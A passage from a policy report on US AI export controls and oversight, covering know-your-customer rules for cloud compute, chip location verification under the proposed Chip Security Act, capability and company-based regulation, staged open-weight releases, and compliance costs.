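So one officer could in principle check a very large site in a few days, provided the officer has a complete list of serial numbers, can look inside servers that customers are using, and can tell a real chip from a replica. The host government usually has to agree to the visit, which gives the company time to prepare. Even a perfect inspection shows only where the chips were that day, so BIS would have to return to find out whether they were still there a month later.

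## How could the gaps be closed, and at what cost?

A new legal duty on AI transfers could have little effect unless it falls on someone who sees the transfer and has a reason to comply. When Colorado and Washington extended background checks to private gun sales, for example, the total number of checks hardly changed. Some reformers would put the AI duty on cloud companies or chip makers. Others would put it on developers, and would decide when it applies by a model's test results, the developer's size or whether the model is openly released.

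### Checking large cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make cloud companies check any customer who uses enough computing power to train a leading model. The threshold would be a total number of operations, initially about the number used to train GPT-4, and officials would revise it regularly. The provider would identify the customer's directors and real owners, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and report customers who matched a list of warning signs. The government could then order the provider to cut a customer off, which it cannot do with chips already sold.

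This would cover computing power rented inside the United States, the largest gap in the rental rules. American proposals since then have mostly been narrower. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, and the November 2026 rule makes chip suppliers ask about customers of data centres abroad. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill mainly about chip sales to China, also has provisions against Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

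A cloud company knows which chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, because it needs those facts to fill the order and bill the customer. It can use them to estimate the number of operations. But it usually cannot see the customer's code or data, so it may not be able to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which prevents them from reading the customer's work. The total number of operations may also be two to four times that of the final training run, because it includes experiments and repeated runs.

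Counting operations would catch long rentals that stay under the November rule's limit on chips. At 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, a tenant with 700 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 418 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, so with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP the provider would get its first warning about this tenant after about seven months.

A single provider would not notice a customer who split the work among several. If the customer rented 700 H100s from each of four providers, the total would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 104 days, but each provider would have seen only a quarter of it. To detect this, the providers would have to compare customers, and antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists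 without revealing the rest. The technique would not help if the customer used four shell companies with different recorded owners.

The usual objection is privacy, because providers would collect the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of a customer's owners and senior staff, and might monitor where the customer's data came from. The R Street Institute adds that an account for a hosted model needs little more than an email address, and that users can easily disguise their location. That is a good argument against checking hundreds of millions of chatbot users, but a weak one against checking rentals of this size. These rentals cost tens of millions of dollars, and customers usually negotiate them with sales staff who already want to know who will pay. The provider would not have to open the customer's files, but without doing so it may never catch a customer who lies about its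 purpose.

### Tracking the chips

A Polish firm can sell its used H200s to a local dealer without anyone outside the two companies learning of it. A registry would change that by recording who holds each chip and where. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would let the Commerce Department keep such a record. It would also require exported AI chips to have some way to show that nobody has diverted them.

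The proposed location-verification requirement has become more flexible. An August 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered in June, would also accept regular on-site audits, or statements from an American company that keeps control of the chips. The amendment would cover only data-centre chips outside the United States, give the department a year from enactment to issue a final rule, and let it waive the requirements if they unduly harmed American competitiveness.

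A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package. If the bill becomes law in December and keeps the deadline from the June text, the requirement will begin around the end of 2027.

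Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a chip could report its location. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The server times the exchange. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

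(4 × 200) ÷ 2 = 400 km

Kuala Lumpur is within that distance of a server in Singapore, but Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and the round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network can cause the same delay.

The proof of identity depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, and a computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China. They propose recognising each chip by its distinctive physical characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. An unplugged chip does not respond, whether it is being smuggled or repaired.

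*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the policy research institute IAPS, considers inspections effective but too expensive for routine use. Video tours cost less, but the chips' owner can stage or fake them. The institute argues that a check can still be useful if smugglers can evade it, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive.

The semiconductor industry's trade association told Congress in March that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable. That objection has since weakened. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips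 ("neoclouds") would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Nvidia gave no timetable. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but confirms a chip's identity cryptographically only on newer generations. The software therefore offers less assurance about the H100s and H200s in the Texas smuggling case. The buyers in that case also got their chips inside the United States, where the June text would not apply.

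Nvidia has also said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says in response that the bill forbids kill switches. That overstates the June text, which states only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require one. Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect. That would let the government disable stolen chips but make Nvidia's objection much harder to answer.

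*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that tracking could reduce paperwork for honest owners by letting them prove that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. The June text similarly calls for the Commerce Department to identify where it could relax export controls for chips with these mechanisms.

### Testing what a model can do

A biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls below every compute threshold in the EU's systemic-risk rules and the American state laws, however dangerous it is. A capability trigger would instead apply when a model passed a test, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Heim and Koessler would use such tests to choose a model's safeguards, and regulators could also use the results to decide whether a developer needs a licence to sell or publish the weights.

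The test would have to come before the transfer and measure what a recipient could do with the weights, rather than what the developer's product allows. Testers would need to remove the safeguards, give the model tools and plenty of time, and perhaps train it further. A low score might still mean only that the testers had not tried hard enough.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues against basing regulation on dangerous properties. Researchers disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them, and some may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one meant being regulated.

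A legislature could remove that incentive by requiring an outside test of every model above a fairly low compute threshold. That would catch more of the small models but require many more testers. It would not solve the measurement problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a capability trigger only for systems that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, and even then with caution.

US officials already judge models' capabilities without publishing a test. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy plan from the advocacy group ARI, states that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". A published test would let developers work out whether their models could be released. The regulator would have to keep some questions secret, though, or developers could train their models to get a reassuring score.

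### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers instead of to particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI, though the figure is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A regulator could examine how such a company vets its staff, guards its technical secrets and uses unreleased models, as well as what it sells.

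One example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took too little compute for California's SB 1047 to have covered it. A company-based rule would have covered it because OpenAI made it. A spending test would also cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue, which the state laws' revenue test misses.

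Such a rule could require covered companies to check everyone who receives their weights, including those who receive them under private licences, which hardly any law now screens. Companies might try to escape the rule by spreading their spending across subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat related companies as one for some purposes, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

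The rule would give the regulator little control over the weights once they left the company. If the laboratory in San Francisco licensed its model to the insurer in Ohio, the regulator could make the laboratory vet the insurer and forbid resale by contract. But the insurer spends far less than $1 billion on AI research, so the regulator would have no direct power over it or over anyone who bought a copy from it. A bankrupt developer could also fall below the spending threshold while its weights were still for sale. A duty attached to the weights, like the one in 4E091, would still apply in both cases.

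Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a broader version of this problem. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in defences, and worry that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

Another company-based approach is a self-regulatory organisation, in which the industry writes rules under a government agency's supervision. An article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. Every frontier developer would have to obey its rules, with appeals to the agency and then to the federal courts. The organisation could add a duty to check buyers faster than Congress could, but its members would write the rules for their own sales.

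### Releasing open weights in stages

OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. A developer today could also release a new model in stages, first offering it only as a hosted service, then giving the weights to outside testers, and publishing them if the testers found no serious problems. The Manhattan Institute's proposal for scheduled releases is similar. Either approach would add a check on the publication of weights, which US export law excludes entirely from its controls.

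Open-source developers object that a small group of approved testers will find fewer flaws than the public would. In October 2023, hundreds of them and their supporters made a similar case for openness in a letter organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Waiting is also harder for a university group than for a large company, because the group may have no servers to host the model on in the meantime. Someone also has to decide who counts as a trusted tester, which could give established companies a way to keep newcomers out.

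Most of these costs would be small if the duty applied only to models more capable than any already public, since few small teams can build one. A deadline would also help, for instance by letting the developer go ahead if the testers had not objected within 30 days. That wait is short compared with the roughly four months that open models take to match closed ones.

A delay may also be too short to learn much. OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2 during its staged release, but a few months without clear misuse reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster. A compulsory delay would also raise the same free-speech problem as any licence to publish, and the White House has so far avoided imposing one. According to R Street, the White House cut a planned 90-day testing period for advanced models to 30 days after companies complained that the longer period would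 slow them down in competing with China. It also made the testing voluntary, and in August it left out American open models.

### What would all this cost?

Published figures are scarce, and the largest come from banking. Egan and Heim expect a know-your-customer scheme for cloud companies to cost little because it would affect few providers, but they give no estimate. They cite the financial crime figures in the table below, and the two paperwork estimates come from BIS.

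| What the figure covers | Estimate | Why it is a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Financial-crime compliance by US financial institutions, 2022 | $40.7 billion | Covers a whole industry and far more than identity checks |
| Budget of FinCEN, the US financial-crime bureau, 2024 | $229 million, including funding for 350 staff | FinCEN oversees far more companies than a cloud regulator would |
| January 2026 policy on chips for China and Macau | About 100 more licence applications a year | Covers one narrow group of sales |
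| January 2025 controls on chips and weights | About 800 more submissions | BIS never enforced them |

The June text of the Chip Security Act orders the Commerce Department to study the costs after the bill becomes law, so Congress would adopt the requirement before seeing the results. No US agency has drafted a rule for a capability trigger or a compulsory staged release, so neither has an official cost estimate.

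High thresholds would spare small developers most of the burden. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller companies because training the largest models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Chip tracking could still burden small businesses, since second-hand owners may be small. The June text lets American companies vouch for their own chips, but a Polish dealer could do so only if the Commerce Secretary considered it reliable. Otherwise, the dealer would need software or an audit.

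Conflicting rules also add to compliance costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states may count training compute differently, so the same model could be covered by one state's law but not another's. A draft House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum federal safeguards but generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). That would reduce the differences between state laws but not eliminate them.

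Nobody can confidently predict how many customers would leave American suppliers, because that depends on how good the alternatives are. Egan and Heim warn that strict American checks could send customers who value privacy to providers elsewhere. R Street thinks the June order against Anthropic encouraged other countries to develop their own AI. Nvidia said in July that the Remote Access Security Act could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The company evidently sees a risk, but it also had a reason to emphasise it while Congress was considering the bill.

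More checks mean more work for BIS, which already has few inspectors. Location software could reduce that work if officers visited only the chips that failed to answer. But when dangerous customers are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose 1,000 customers rent enough computing power to need a check, and five of them are fronts. If the check flags 80 per cent of the fronts and 5 per cent of the honest customers:

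Fronts flagged: 5 × 0.80 = 4

Honest customers flagged: 995 × 0.05 ≈ 50

About 13 of every 14 flagged customers would be honest. That is tolerable if a flag only leads to a few more questions, but not if the provider has to cut the customer off. Penalties can make this worse by encouraging companies to report anything doubtful. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

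### What can one country do alone?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but some of the most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023. Chinese companies kept buying machines that the controls did not yet cover, and in the first quarter of 2024 they accounted for almost half of ASML's system sales. Eastland reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. The controls probably explain some of that fall, though Chinese factories had also stocked up and demand had grown elsewhere.

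Congress may soon put more pressure on these allies. The Match Act, which lawmakers have also attached to the defence bill, would require the administration to negotiate with them first and then apply American controls to their companies. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes this as compelling allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The United States can make this threat because foreign machines often depend on American parts and technology. If it carried out the threat, allied companies would lose sales and have a stronger reason to replace those parts.

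Chip tracking also requires cooperation from foreign governments. American software can report that a server in Johor has stopped responding, but an inspector needs Malaysia's permission to look for it. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. In November its trade ministry said it would not let anyone use the country "to get around export controls", according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

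Egan and Heim would model oversight of cloud customers on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards, and its members then examine business from those countries more closely. A similar body for computing power would have some leverage even if several countries refused to join, because data centre operators in those countries would still want American chips.

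The United States has much less leverage over model weights. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that governments can fairly easily regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but that verifying AI development worldwide is much harder than verification was for earlier technologies with military uses. A rule requiring only American developers to test open models before release would matter most when an American company was the first to build a dangerous model, and only until a developer elsewhere published one that could do the same.
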